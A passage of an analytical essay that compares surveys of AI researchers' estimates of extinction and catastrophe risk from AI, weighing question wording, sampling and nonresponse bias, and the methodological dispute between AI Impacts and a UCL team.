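| LEAP, 2026 | Chance of an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 | Median 62% |

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues is the closest to ESPAI in its population and response rate. Its median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 2%, while ESPAI's was 5% both before and after 2019. Researchers are unlikely to have become less worried by 2019 and then returned to exactly their earlier level of concern.

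One possible reason for the gap is that the two surveys defined HLMI differently. AI Impacts notes that Zhang and colleagues changed the definition and reworded many questions, so much of their data isn't directly comparable with ESPAI's. Their definition required machines to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them, which is less demanding than ESPAI's requirement that machines do every task better and more cheaply. Respondents may well have thought the less capable machines less dangerous.

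The gap may also be smaller than the medians suggest. People seldom answer 3% or 4%, so a median can drop from 5% to 2% as soon as slightly fewer than half of respondents give 5% or more. In the 2023 ESPAI, 57.8% gave 5% or more. A difference of eight or ten points in that share would be enough to produce the two medians, and ordinary differences in who responded could easily cause it. But the comparison doesn't show which sample was more representative.

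The 36% from the language-processing survey is close to the 38% of ESPAI respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, but this agreement means very little. In the language-processing survey, one person may call a 1% risk plausible while another reserves the word for something fairly likely. That survey's question also covers more events than ESPAI's, because a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war could leave most of humanity alive.

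The AI experts in the forecasting tournament gave extinction only a 3% chance, even though its recruitment should have favoured worried people. The organisers contacted university departments, research labs and groups working on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. They then chose 80 experts, 32 of them in AI, from hundreds of volunteers.

Some of the difference from ESPAI's 5% is presumably because the two surveys used different questions. The tournament's question covered literal extinction before 2100, whereas ESPAI's main question has no time limit and includes severe and permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts lists this as a weakness of its own survey, because it can't tell how much of the 5% refers to extinction. It suspects the share is low, since some respondents wrote comments about other disasters. Quoting ESPAI as giving a 5% chance of extinction therefore overstates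 its result, even if the sample is representative.

### One main worry

UCL's 3.4% is the figure that critics of ESPAI could most easily misuse, because it measures what researchers prioritize, not how likely they think an outcome is. It still helps show what researchers think about unprompted.

The 3% figure is also narrow because it counts only answers categorized as existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Related categories included "alignment and control" (4.0% of answers), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these make up at most 12% of answers, or less if the categories overlap. Ananya Karanam of the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, who did most of the coding, writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger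 group worried about controlling future systems. She still concludes that such fears are a small part of the picture, and the 12% maximum supports that conclusion.

Among researchers who thought AGI inevitable, 5% mentioned existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. The second group was much more likely to worry about hype (10% against 2%). This makes Dietterich's objection to ESPAI's premise relevant to nonresponse. People who reject the idea of AGI also worry less about its dangers, so a survey that annoys them will lose some of its least worried respondents.

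A survey can appear to show widespread scepticism or widespread concern depending on which statement respondents see. Among Field's 111 respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, while 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 20% must have agreed with both.

Field's sample also has obvious problems. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, but the list also included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts and participants in a fellowship for AI safety researchers. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample and disagreed very strongly with the statement that the risks are overstated, giving it an average rating of 1.57 on the five-point scale. Removing them would raise the overall average modestly, from 3.13 to about 3.29.

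When surveys ask about benefits and risks together, researchers seem hopeful but not complacent. In UCL's survey, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% said the risks are greater. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the survey by Bao and colleagues classed 41% of AI scientists as ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of LEAP's experts expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public.

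ESPAI has the same mixture of optimism and concern. Of the respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, nearly half still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, according to AI Impacts. Since the other surveys recruited people in different ways, this pattern probably isn't due to who answered ESPAI, though all the surveys could still be biased in the same direction.

The 62% that LEAP's experts gave for a major AI-driven disaster is weak evidence of alarm, because the threshold was 50 deaths, which is far below human extinction. The panel also included superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, whom the Forecasting Research Institute recruited for that record rather than for any interest in AI. Their median on the same question was 70%, so the experts' high figure is unlikely to result from worried experts being keener to join.

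### The dispute between AI Impacts and the UCL team

The organisers of the two largest surveys have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking them for probabilities reveals little about their uncertainty or the diversity of their views. The complaint about diversity is rather unfair. ESPAI's answers range from 0% to far above 25%, and its organisers published the whole distribution and asked about eleven kinds of harm. The complaint about uncertainty is fair, because a single number can't show how confident somebody is, or why.

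AI Impacts replies that UCL's method appears worse in most relevant ways. It objects that the UCL team had a lower response rate, apparently did not check on nonrespondents, was not transparent about how it chose whom to survey, and apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys.

For their 2026 paper, the UCL team took 43,325 papers posted on arXiv in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024, found 165,226 authors, and chose 99,516 of them at random. An outsider could follow those steps, although the team confusingly calls the result a "purposive, convenience" sample.

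The missing fifth consists of the 1,058 people the team excluded because they had not agreed to the consent form. Many of them may have clicked "no" and gone straight to the end, which survey software can record as a completed survey. If so, the team discarded hardly any real answers.

UCL's survey lacks a check on nonrespondents, so the direction of its nonresponse bias is unknown. People who like answering questions about AI and society may be more interested than their colleagues in misuse, bias and jobs. If so, the survey would understate how many researchers put existential risk first. A similar selection effect might lead ESPAI to overstate how likely researchers think existential risk is.

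### Why a gap between surveys does not measure nonresponse

Comparing ESPAI with UCL's survey can't isolate nonresponse bias, because the two differ in much more than who responded. ESPAI invited authors from six selective venues, while UCL's survey was open to anyone who had written a paper in the right categories, including social scientists and people who use AI in other fields. ESPAI also paid respondents, which UCL's survey did not, and asked for probabilities rather than worries. The surveys took place nine months apart. Any of these differences could move a result by more than a few points.

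Agreement between surveys is hard to interpret because biases can cancel out. For example, a question that makes the risk sound remote can offset a sample that is more worried than the field as a whole. Two surveys can also share a bias if the same kind of researcher tends to answer both.

ESPAI's organisers came close to a proper comparison in 2022, when they randomly divided the authors between ESPAI and another survey. If both surveys had opened with the same question about extinction, any difference in the answers beyond chance would have come from who responded to each invitation.

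AI Impacts and the UCL team could do this deliberately by each writing to half of a shared list, under its own name and payment policy, and asking ESPAI's extinction question first. With the 2023 list, each team would have about 9,230 addresses. If 15% answered one team and 7% the other, a gap of roughly 4.5 points in the share who put the probability of extinction at 10% or more would be hard to attribute to random variation. The experiment would test whether AI Impacts' name and methods attract more worried respondents than those of a university team with no link to effective altruism. It would not measure the views of people who would ignore both teams.

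### Groups chosen for their concern

Some surveys are not designed to represent AI researchers and are examples of very strong selection. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. The organisers had invited people who work on such risks, and published answers only from those who consented. They warned that the sample probably leans towards people who already think the risks deserve attention. The question covered every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, not only AI.

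None of the summit's attendees answered below 5%, whereas 42% of respondents to the 2023 ESPAI gave extremely bad outcomes a probability below 5%. The questions differ, but the gap is large enough to rule out the crudest version of the criticism of ESPAI, that it mostly polled the AI safety community. If a tenth of ESPAI's respondents had answered its main extinction question as the summit's attendees answered theirs, the mean among the rest would still have been about 14%, compared with the published mean of 16%.
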